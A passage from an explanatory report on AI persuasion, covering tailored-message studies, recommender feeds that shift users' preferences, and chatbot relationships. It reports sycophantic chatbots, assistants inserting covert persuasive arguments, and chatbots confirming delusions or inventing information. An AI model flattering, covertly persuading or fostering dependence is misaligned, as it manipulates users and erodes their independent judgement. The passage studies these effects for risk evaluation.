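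| Replies in the conversation | The saver has just objected that inflation will eat up the returns | "With 3% inflation, the steady fund would still come out about 5% ahead in a good year." |

Researchers call all of these personalisation, which is one reason why their results seem to conflict.

### Ads matched to personality

*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In one, GPT-3 wrote an iPhone ad for "someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone reserved and quiet, along with similar pairs for other traits. Participants compared the ads in each pair and then took a personality test. Extraverts tended to prefer the ad written for extraverts. The same pattern appeared for openness and conscientiousness but not for agreeableness. In a follow-up, telling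 people that an AI had written the ads for different personalities made no detectable difference.

Across the seven studies, 30 of the 33 effects were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant. But most of the tests compared ads matched to a person with ads matched to someone else, so they could not show whether a matched ad was better than an ordinary one.

The last study did include ordinary ads, which ChatGPT wrote for each of 297 people based on their most pronounced trait. People who first saw a tailored ad for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. For Nike sneakers, the difference was about $5, which could have been due to chance.

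Matz and colleagues suggest that ads for a trip can be tailored more meaningfully than ads for a pair of shoes. The ad for extraverts promised nightlife and new friends, while the ad for people low in conscientiousness promised a weekend without schedules. Visitors to Rome can have both, so the ads may have worked partly by giving people good reasons to go.

### Debates with GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate topics such as school uniforms in typed, ten-minute sessions. Each participant defended a randomly chosen side against GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents also received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

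The table compares the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent. The baseline is a human opponent without the personal information.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal information | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without it | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with it | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% combines the effect of replacing a human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the information. The effect of personalisation alone is the ratio of the last two rows, 1.812 / 1.219, or about 1.49.

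The paper originally reported that this difference was statistically significant. In September 2026, *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew that claim because of a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that the information raised the odds by 48.7%, with an interval from −2.9% to +127.6% (P = 0.07). The experiment is therefore consistent with either a large benefit from tailoring or no benefit.

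Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave GPT-4 similar profiles of its readers, plus a description of a value that mattered to each of them. Its texts on ten political issues changed opinions no more than neutral texts did, so a profile evidently does not make a text persuasive by itself. The study included no untailored GPT-4 texts, so the effect of the profiles remains unknown. A much smaller model, which the researchers had trained on persuasive arguments, used the same profiles, and its texts changed opinions roughly three times as much as GPT-4's did.

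### What people say they believe

Tailoring to stated reasons should have a better chance of persuading someone, because the AI can answer the beliefs behind their opinion. In 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried this in three ways. They gave models the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation for it. They also trained models on conversations labelled with the same information and nine demographic and political details. In the third method, they used a second model to choose the reply it predicted would be most persuasive to that participant.

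On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about 5%.

Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, found a more conditional benefit from tailoring among 813 people in China who discussed genetically modified food with a DeepSeek chatbot. All versions of the chatbot made people more favourable to the food. A tailored version was more persuasive than the generic one only when it was given both a person's demographics and their beliefs about the risks, and mainly among people who already viewed the risks positively. Tailoring was less effective among sceptics, whom a health campaign would most want to reach.

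### Assistants that remember

An assistant that remembers past chats can learn about a person without asking for a profile. Canfer Akbulut, who also led the manipulation study, tested this with colleagues at Google DeepMind in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI received summaries of the person's earlier conversations, another received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third received neither.

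After the first day, people with either personalised version were less inclined to take the AI's advice than those with the plain one (d = −0.35 for memory and −0.41 for the questionnaire). There were no earlier conversations to remember, so memory cannot explain this. The researchers suggest that the instructions to personalise may have been responsible, perhaps because the AI seemed presumptuous. The gap narrowed over the week, especially for the questionnaire group.

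On the last day, participants judged an AI's ideas for unusual uses of a household object. Those who had used the version with memory accepted slightly more of the plausible ideas (d = 0.17), but no more of the impossible ones. That would be a fairly benign kind of trust, though the analysis was exploratory and the result may be due to chance. The rate at which participants revealed personal details also grew faster in the memory group, which would give a real assistant more material for tailoring its messages.

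Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied covert persuasion by an AI assistant familiar to its user. They built a chatbot platform and asked participants who already used AI to bring over a summary of their preferences. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants' assistants began arguing against the user's views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

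Eight weeks of conversations with a chatbot that sometimes made hidden arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. One openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden arguments were short and appeared in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw one. But even among people who saw one, the estimated effect was only 0.068.

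The control group's assistants could use the same kind of personal preferences, so the experiment does not measure how much tailoring helped. It does suggest that familiarity does not make a passing remark very persuasive. The assistant's aim was not entirely hidden, since people in the treated group were slightly more likely to say that it was trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to keep using it.

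### Why the results differ

The measured benefit of tailoring a message depends on what the message is compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared donation appeals matched to the reader, appeals matched to someone else, and generic appeals. The mismatched appeals did worst in both studies, but the matched appeals beat the generic ones in only one. Suppose a matched ad scores 52, a generic ad 50 and a mismatched ad 44. Comparing the matched and mismatched ads would show a benefit of 8 points, but an advertiser who switched from the generic ad to the matched one would gain only 2.

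A profile has an even harder baseline to beat in a conversation, because an AI without one can still respond to what the person writes. By the second message, a saver may have told it what worries them about the risky fund. In the British experiments, the "non-personalised" models had an average of seven turns to pick up such details, so a profile could add only what those turns had not revealed.

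Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. Choosing the right argument may matter more under that limit than in a long conversation, where the AI can make a dozen claims and the person can pick out the relevant one. If the benefit is real, this might help explain why their estimate is larger.

The choice of data matters too, but researchers disagree about how. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) defend their earlier experiment, in which tailoring political messages to ten demographic attributes did not help. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz had argued that this result was to be expected because psychological traits are richer than demographics. Hackenburg and Margetts answer that age, race and party strongly shape political opinions, and that real campaigns can get this information much more easily than personality scores.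 But they agree that their model personalised the messages only slightly.

People may rate a tailored message highly without acting on it. When Matz and colleagues showed each person only one version of an ad or political speech, matching improved its ratings but had no clear effect on how much people would pay or donate. In a meta-analysis of 53 experiments, summarised by the advertising research body ARF, personalised ads did better on average, but the experiments measured attitudes and intentions. There is less evidence on AI, and *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) identified only one study that had explicitly used personalisation.

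El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, ran AI-written ads on Meta's platforms in the UK. Tailoring the ads to men, women, younger adults or older adults did not significantly increase likes, comments and other engagement. One version significantly reduced engagement among older adults, even though participants in a survey favoured it when judging what would appeal to their peers. Meta's software chose which users saw each ad, so this was not a clean experiment, but any real advertiser on the platform would face the same software.

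### A grade or a multiplier

The evidence better supports treating personalisation as something that changes how well arguments, frames and emotional appeals work than as a grade of its own. A separate grade would have to influence people in a way that those do not. To influence someone with a profile, an AI has to use it to choose an argument, a frame or an appeal.

When Salvi and colleagues compared GPT-4's writing with and without personal information, they found no meaningful difference in style. They suspect the information affected which issues GPT-4 raised. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes trials in which the facts stayed the same and only their presentation changed. In those trials, personalised messages did no better than a single generic one, and all of them moved opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The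 benefit of tailoring may therefore come mainly from the choice of what to say.

It is less clear that tailoring literally multiplies a message's effect. Suppose a plain argument moves savers by 10 points and a frightening story moves them by 4. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise these effects to 15 and 6, whereas a separate channel that added 3 points would raise them to 13 and 7. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding the same personal information to several kinds of message, but they would need a benefit larger than 0.43 points. The multiplier can also be below 1, as it was for the wrongly tailored donation appeals.

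Two examples show why the size of the multiplier is not enough to grade the risk. In the first, a doctor recommends a blood thinner to a carpenter. She explains that it will lower his risk of a stroke but make cuts bleed for longer, which matters because he works with saws. She tailors her explanation to his job because his job bears on the decision.

In the other, a scammer uses an AI to write to a widow a week after her husband's funeral. The email names him and his hospice, both taken from an online obituary, and tells her to pay an overdue premium by Friday or lose his life insurance. The personal details are true but irrelevant to whether she owes the money. They make the lie more believable, and her grief may make her less likely to check it.

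The reason-sensitivity test can separate these cases if evaluators run it with and without the personal information. The figures here are invented.

| Message | Persuades people who have good reason to agree | Persuades people who do not | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor, general explanation | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Doctor, tailored explanation | 75% | 20% | 55 points |
| Scam, generic email | 2% | 2% | 0 points |
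| Scam, tailored email | 12% | 12% | 0 points |

For the scam, the first group would be widows who really do have an unpaid premium. Tailoring makes the email six times as effective, but its effect depends no more than before on whether the recipient has an unpaid premium. Tailoring makes the doctor more persuasive when the drug is suitable and less persuasive when it is not, so her patients make better decisions. The five-grade scale would still put both tailored messages at grade 4.

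The best argument for keeping a separate grade is that some weaknesses can be exploited only by someone who knows about them. Without the obituary, the scammer would not have known whom to write to or when. Tailored messages are also hard to audit, and Matz and colleagues warn that it would be nearly impossible to reconstruct what each viewer saw. These are good reasons to record that a message is tailored and to test it on vulnerable people, but an evaluator can do this without ranking every tailored explanation above every frightening advertisement.

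A tailored message should therefore get the same grade as the argument, frame or appeal it contains, and the grader should note separately what personal information the AI used and why. The father's losses in 2008 are hard to grade this way. They are almost no help in predicting how either fund will perform, but mentioning them might remind the saver how badly her family would cope with a loss.

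## Recommender feeds and repeated exposure

The second form of grade 4 involves no message from the AI. A recommender system can influence a user through what it repeatedly shows them, without altering any post. Suppose that every evening a saver's video feed shows someone getting rich from the risky fund. She may come to think that such gains are normal, although none of the videos says so and the system has made no claim about funds.

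Newspapers set agendas in a similar way, but all their readers get the same front page. A feed differs from user to user, and each user's behavior affects what the system selects next.

### How a feed is ranked

Ranking algorithms choose posts largely by predicting which ones will get views, clicks, watch time and other engagement, according to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026).

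1. The system gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
2. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like, share or comment on each post.
3. The system combines these predictions into a score, giving some actions more weight than others.
4. It shows the highest-scoring posts first, records how the user responds and uses that record for its next predictions.

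In an invented example, a platform counts one comment as ten likes. A saver has a 20% chance of liking a sober explanation of the steady fund and a 1% chance of commenting on it, so the explanation scores 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30. For a video called "How I doubled my money", the chances are 15% and 4%, so it scores 0.15 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.55. The platform shows the video first, even though she is more likely to like the explanation. The score does not account for which fund suits her.

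Her comment may well be a complaint, but it still counts as engagement. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* explains that each interaction refines the user's profile and therefore the next recommendations. The user may change as well. After a month of such videos, the saver might really have become interested in the risky fund, and the feed's recommendations would have made an initially wrong prediction true.

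### Preferences that are easier to satisfy

Training a recommender to get the next click rewards it for matching the user's current tastes. Training it to keep the user engaged for longer can also reward changing those tastes, because some are easier to satisfy than others. For example, a viewer who likes videos about steady funds may run out of new ones in a week, so the recommender could keep them watching by getting them interested in day trading, which has a constant supply of new videos.

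Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied this in a simulation. They represent a user's preferences and each item of content as lists of numbers, *u* and *x*. Engagement is the product *u*·*x*, which is large when the item matches the preferences. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one, usually a good match. The user's preferences then shift to better fit the content the user expects to see.

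The researchers designed the simulation so that users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made those users more profitable to serve. They then scored each recommender's choices by users' preferences at the time, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

| Recommender | Current preferences | Original preferences | Random-feed preferences |
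|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender did best on the usual measure, but its choices had no value when judged by the users' original preferences. It had moved users' preferences into one small region of the possible range. The recommender trained for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree, so short-term training does not prevent the problem.

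The penalty largely worked, although it reduced engagement by about 30%. It also has a conceptual problem, because people often want their tastes to change. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommendation has had an induced preference shift, and may be glad of it. Carroll and colleagues therefore treat a large departure from the random-feed baseline as a reason to investigate, and accept that their method will penalise some harmless recommenders.

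The simulation shows that ordinary engagement training can shift users' preferences without anyone intending it. It cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose a setting in which shifting preferences increased engagement. Measuring the frequency would require experiments on real users.

### Changing the feeds of Facebook users

In the best-known early experiment, Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week in January 2012. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Those who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words and slightly more negative words in their own posts. The largest effect in the results, published in 2014, was d = 0.02, or about one word in a thousand.

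Kramer and colleagues called their finding emotional contagion, but they measured the words people used in their posts rather than their moods. Someone whose friends seem gloomy may avoid posting about a wonderful holiday because it seems tactless.

Facebook had not asked these users whether they wanted to take part. According to *The ethics and editorial challenges of internet-based research*, the public outcry made the ethics of such research a prominent issue. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, avoided the problem by observing Twitter users for a week without changing what they saw. The drawback is that people who follow each other may post in the same mood because they are reacting to the same events.

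In later experiments, researchers asked users for consent. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones, which put the newest posts first, for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). The sample included about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

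The chronological feeds substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. They also showed people more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. But Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, in how far apart people were on the issues, or in affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel toward their own party than the other). A companion experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds for three months. This did not detectably change political attitudes either, but it reduced people's knowledge of the news.

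*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes a third experiment, which had 23,377 participants and also ran for three months. The researchers reduced the share of posts from politically like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. They detected no change in any of their eight main measures of political attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

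Meta, which owns both platforms, took part in these studies but could not block publication. The results are strong evidence that changing an established user's feed for a few months has little effect on their politics, but weaker evidence about how the feed affected that user in the first place.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested this difference directly. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 Americans to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could study both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

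Turning on the algorithmic feed moved an overall index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithmic feed off had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

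The algorithmic feed contained more posts from conservatives and political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations. It also led people to follow new accounts. Among those who switched to it, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. If those who switched had then gone back to a chronological feed, the share of posts from conservative accounts would have been 9.0 percentage points higher than in the other group's feeds.

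This helps explain why turning the algorithm off did so little. An influence can last because it changed the person's mind, or because the person now follows accounts that renew it every day. Someone who defined depth by persistence would count both as deep, but the second might disappear if the person unfollowed a few accounts.

The comparison has a weakness, because people had chosen their original feeds, and those who had chosen a chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues could not rule out differences in personality. The shift also came mainly from Republicans and independents. Another platform, or X under another owner, might shift users in a different direction or not at all.

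### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025) describes a ten-day experiment on X that changed only one kind of content in the feed. The 1,256 participants first used X normally for three days during the 2024 presidential campaign. For the next seven days, a browser extension reordered some participants' feeds.

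The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes an experiment with a browser extension that changed people's social media feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others. People who saw fewer ended up 2.11 points warmer toward the opposing party on a 100-point scale, with an interval from 0.15 to 4.06, and people who saw more ended up about two points colder.

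The posts also affected emotions, but only briefly. In surveys placed inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points lower, and those who saw more rated it about 5 points higher. A survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions.

About 74% of participants noticed no change in their experience of X. Users could read every post, but Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they "basically" could not notice the reranking.

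A feed can mislead a user who judges each post sensibly if she treats the feed as a fair sample of what people think or do. If 2% of an opposing party's supporters are abusive but they write 30% of the posts she sees, her low opinion of the party is a reasonable conclusion from a very unrepresentative sample. A saver who sees posts only from people who made money in a risky fund makes the same mistake if he assumes their results are typical.

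The method of grading a tailored message by the argument, frame or appeal it contains therefore does not work for a feed. An evaluator could give every video in the saver's feed a low grade and still miss the effect of selecting them. As with one-sided facts, the evaluator would have to test the whole selection against a reference, such as a random sample of videos about the fund.

### Six months on three platforms

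Stray and colleagues ran the longest of these experiments, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. Participants saw either the platforms' normal feeds or one of five alternatives. One alternative added posts from credible news sources, and another promoted compassionate or well-reasoned posts and demoted insults and outrage.

Taken together, the alternatives reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other party shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100. The alternatives had no significant effect on support for political violence, empathy, well-being or knowledge of the news.

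People spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but slightly more on X, so a less divisive feed does not always reduce engagement. They also reported somewhat worse experiences on social media. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect on polarisation might be larger if it also worked on phones, where people do most of their scrolling.

### Decades of television

The idea that repeated exposure slowly changes people's picture of the world is much older than social media. In the late 1960s, the communication scholar George Gerbner began to study the long-term effects of watching television, which he called cultivation. Television drama contained far more violence than ordinary life, so he predicted that heavy viewers would come to see the world as more dangerous. In surveys, heavy viewers did tend to overestimate their chances of becoming victims of violence and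 to trust other people less.

The link is weak. In 1997, Michael Morgan and James Shanahan combined two decades of this research and found an average correlation of about 0.09, so viewing accounted for less than 1% of the differences between people (0.09² = 0.008). Television may not cause even that small difference. Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald reported in 1979 that the overall link between viewing and fear in Toronto disappeared once they controlled for crime in people's neighbourhoods. People in dangerous areas had more reason to be afraid and also watched more television.

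Gerbner's defence was that almost everyone watched a lot of television. If light viewers have absorbed much of the same picture of the world, from their own viewing and from the people around them, comparing them with heavy viewers will understate television's total effect. That could be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, because hardly anyone can serve as a control group.

### Whether small effects add up

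A simple model shows why duration matters. Suppose a feed pushes a user's opinion by 0.1 percentage points each day, and 5% of the accumulated shift fades before the next push. The total levels off at 2 points, where the 5% daily loss equals the 0.1-point push. If nothing fades, the total reaches 10 points after 100 days. These numbers are hypothetical.

| Days of exposure | 5% fades each day | 0.5% fades each day | Nothing fades |
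|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 49 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 7.9 | 10.0 |
| 365 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 36.5 |

After a week, the three versions differ by only 0.1 points. Piccardi and colleagues' estimate had a margin of error of almost 2 points either way, so an experiment like theirs could not distinguish a shift that will soon level off from one that will keep growing for years.

The longer trials suggest that the effect levels off. If the 2-point change in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment had kept growing at the same rate, it would have reached about 30 points in 100 days. Stray and colleagues found a change of 1.5 points in a six-month study. They suspect this is a stable level, since users generally finish adjusting to a new algorithm within about three months. The comparison is rough, because the two studies changed feeds in different ways, and one measured warmth toward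 the opposing party while the other measured the gap between parties.

The chatbot experiments hint that part of an influence may fade quickly and the rest slowly, rather than all of it fading at a constant rate. In the 2025 British study, about 40% of the effect remained after a month. At a constant rate, that would mean losing about 3% a day, leaving only about 1% after five months. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues found that about 15% of the AI's effect remained five to ten months after the 2026 contest. If 15% of each daily push of 0.1 points never faded, that part alone would add up to only about 0.1 points in a week but 5.5 points in a year.

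Experiments that remove an influence also cannot detect effects that persist without it. In the model, three months without the feed would erase nearly all of a 2-point shift that faded by 5% a day, but none of a shift that did not fade. The lack of change in the 2020 experiments could therefore mean that the feeds had hardly any effect on politics, or that their effect had already become permanent. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot capture the cumulative effects of years on Facebook, although they found no sign that results varied with how long people had used it. The University of St.Gallen, where co-author Roland Hodler works, suggests in its account of the experiment on X's algorithm that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

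Trials on individuals also leave everyone else's feed unchanged. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that a ranking algorithm can change what people write by rewarding some kinds of posts more than others. A participant whose feed becomes calmer for three months still sees posts from people who learned to write for the existing algorithm.

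Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked at Facebook and Twitter, tried to allow for such differences in *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* He estimates that the total effect of social media on affective polarisation could be 10 or 20 times what the 2020 experiments measured. He puts the measured effect below 0.03 standard deviations, so the total could be as high as 0.6, just over half of the rise of 1.1 standard deviations in the United States over 40 years. But he doubts that social media caused most of the rise. Polarisation had been growing for 20 years before social media existed, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar increase.

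A small average effect can also hide large effects on a few people. If a feed moved 1% of users by 20 points and nobody else, the average shift would be 0.2 points. The Centre for Future Generations cites the case of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who died from self-harm. In her last six months, platforms had shown her more than 2,100 items related to depression, self-harm and suicide, some of which she had not looked for. An inquest concluded that she had been suffering from the negative effects of online content. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effects in any of 272 subgroup tests, but they tested political attitudes, so their results provide little evidence about vulnerable teenagers.

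A better trial would begin when people first join a platform, before they have built up a history with its algorithm. It would randomly assign them to different feeds, survey them several times over a year or more, and then switch some to another feed to see which effects fade. Researchers would also need to track which accounts people follow and report how many people changed a great deal, as well as the average change. Platforms already hold most of the behavioural data for such a study, but outside researchers can rarely get it without the platforms' cooperation.

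## Long-running relationships with chatbots

The third form of grade 4 is influence through a relationship. Over weeks of conversation, a person may come to trust a chatbot, grow attached to it or habitually defer to it, and then accept advice they would once have questioned. Suppose the saver has talked with the same assistant every evening for two months about her job, her sister and her trouble sleeping. When she asks about the two funds, it replies "Go 80/20", and she moves the money without asking why. The reply contains no argument, frame or emotional appeal, so an evaluator who grades messages only by their contents would miss the influence.

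Trust is often reasonable. A patient whose doctor's advice has usually turned out well has evidence for trusting it, even if she can't judge the medical details. The saver would have similar evidence if the assistant had a good record on money. But she may trust it because it is kind to her, which has no bearing on the funds. She may also have no way to find out that its advice is poor. In the experiments with consistently wrong AI assistants, people who never learned the right answers followed the wrong assistant at least as readily as the correct one.

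### How a chatbot gains trust

One way a chatbot can influence its users is through sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what they think whether or not they are right. Training can encourage this tendency because it relies partly on people's ratings of replies, and people often like replies that agree with them.

A chatbot with memory can ask a user about last week's quarrel with a sister, as a friend would. Its availability may matter as much, because the user can talk to it at any hour and doesn't have to listen to its problems in return. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a woman who talked to a chatbot about possibly losing her boyfriend, and was sad to be doing so because she felt she had nobody else. Another participant had several conversations with a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked, and came to depend on it for guidance.

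Some users also treat the chatbot as an authority. They may start by asking for its opinion and end up telling it that it knows better than they do.

### 1.5 million conversations with Claude

The largest study of these patterns, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. It used language models to rate whether about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 could make users' beliefs less accurate, replace users' own value judgements, or lead users to act against their values. In the saver's case, the assistant might confirm her suspicion that her sister is after the money, tell her that her sister deserves to be cut off, or write the message cutting her sister off.

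The table shows what separates the levels of severity, with approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI leaves a minor error uncorrected (1 in 60) | The AI validates a questionable belief (1 in 245) | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information (1 in 1,300) |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion (1 in 70) | The AI becomes the judge of right and wrong (1 in 210) | The user systematically hands moral judgements to the AI (1 in 2,100) |
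| Actions | The user asks for direction on minor decisions (1 in 47) | The user repeatedly asks what to do about some significant decisions (1 in 113) | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life (1 in 6,000) |

For beliefs, severity depends mostly on what the AI tells the user, but for values and actions it depends on how much the user delegates to the AI. This makes long relationships hard to rate, because Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time. Someone who asks Claude to settle one small decision every day might have hundreds of conversations that each look mild.

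Moderate or severe cases occurred in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the highest rate for any topic, and in less than 1% of conversations about software. The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make distortion more likely. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations, severe attachment in 1 in 1,200, severe dependence in 1 in 2,500 and extreme deference to the AI's authority in 1 in 3,900. Distortion generally became more common as each factor became more severe.

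These figures measure the potential for harm, since a transcript rarely shows a person's real values or what they did next. The researchers did find signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their values in 0.018%. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it; a recurring complaint was "it wasn't me". The true rates could be higher, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not go back and tell it.

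The ratings are also imprecise. More than 95% were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a rater who called every conversation mild would be within one level on all but the severe ones.

In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted against their values, but users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to rate the conversations favorably. A developer who relied on user feedback might therefore notice messages that users regretted but miss the false beliefs.

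Training on such feedback could make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite distortion. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the share of distorting replies stayed about the same, so the model did little to encourage or prevent distortion.

Potentially distorting conversations became more common in the rated sample between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause could be changes in the models, changes in who leaves ratings, or users' growing willingness to discuss personal problems.

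According to Anthropic, users in these conversations mostly asked for verdicts and scripts themselves, and Claude provided them. But as with loot boxes, a person can ask for something without consenting to its later effects.

### What agreement does to people

Even brief contact with a sycophantic AI can affect how people handle a quarrel. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic responses raised people's ratings of how right they were by 1.08 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 0.53 points. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again.

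Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed this up over three weeks in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or none. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship. They chose topics on which the user might be about to do something unwise, so that agreeing with the user could do harm.

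At the end of the study, people who had used the sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20). They felt almost as well understood by the AI as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points compared with 0.56 in the neutral group. Ibrahim and colleagues think much of the dissatisfaction comes from comparing friends with an AI that always understands, which makes the friends seem less understanding.

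Despite fears, the sycophantic AI did not detectably reduce the time people spent with others, their intellectual humility or how well understood they felt by other people. The effects that did appear were not concentrated among people with few friends.

Giving users a choice of chatbot might not help. In another of the experiments, 500 people briefly tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because they felt it understood them best, and were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

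In the five-day Google DeepMind trial of assistants with and without memory, Akbulut and colleagues also found signs that AI advice can affect human relationships. Participants who used the plain assistant or the one with memory became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, but those whose assistant had a profile from a questionnaire did not. The researchers suggest that the assistant with the profile seemed more like a machine and so was a less natural substitute for a friend, but they did not test this.

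### Month-long trials

The best evidence on attachment comes from a study by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, professed feelings and showed an interest in the user's life, while the least was cold and formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

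People initially found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, out of 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Yet sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on average with the relationship-seeking versions, and it increased over the month, mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to how people can keep wanting something even after they have come to enjoy it less.

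About 23% of participants became sadder about parting from the AI while liking it less. The researchers estimate that one more person would develop this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one. The pattern is not a diagnosis of addiction, and missing a daily conversation is not in itself a disorder.

The effects peaked at moderate warmth, and a typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to that peak. The warmest version put some people off, so a developer that tested only an extremely affectionate chatbot could underestimate the attachment that its ordinary product creates.

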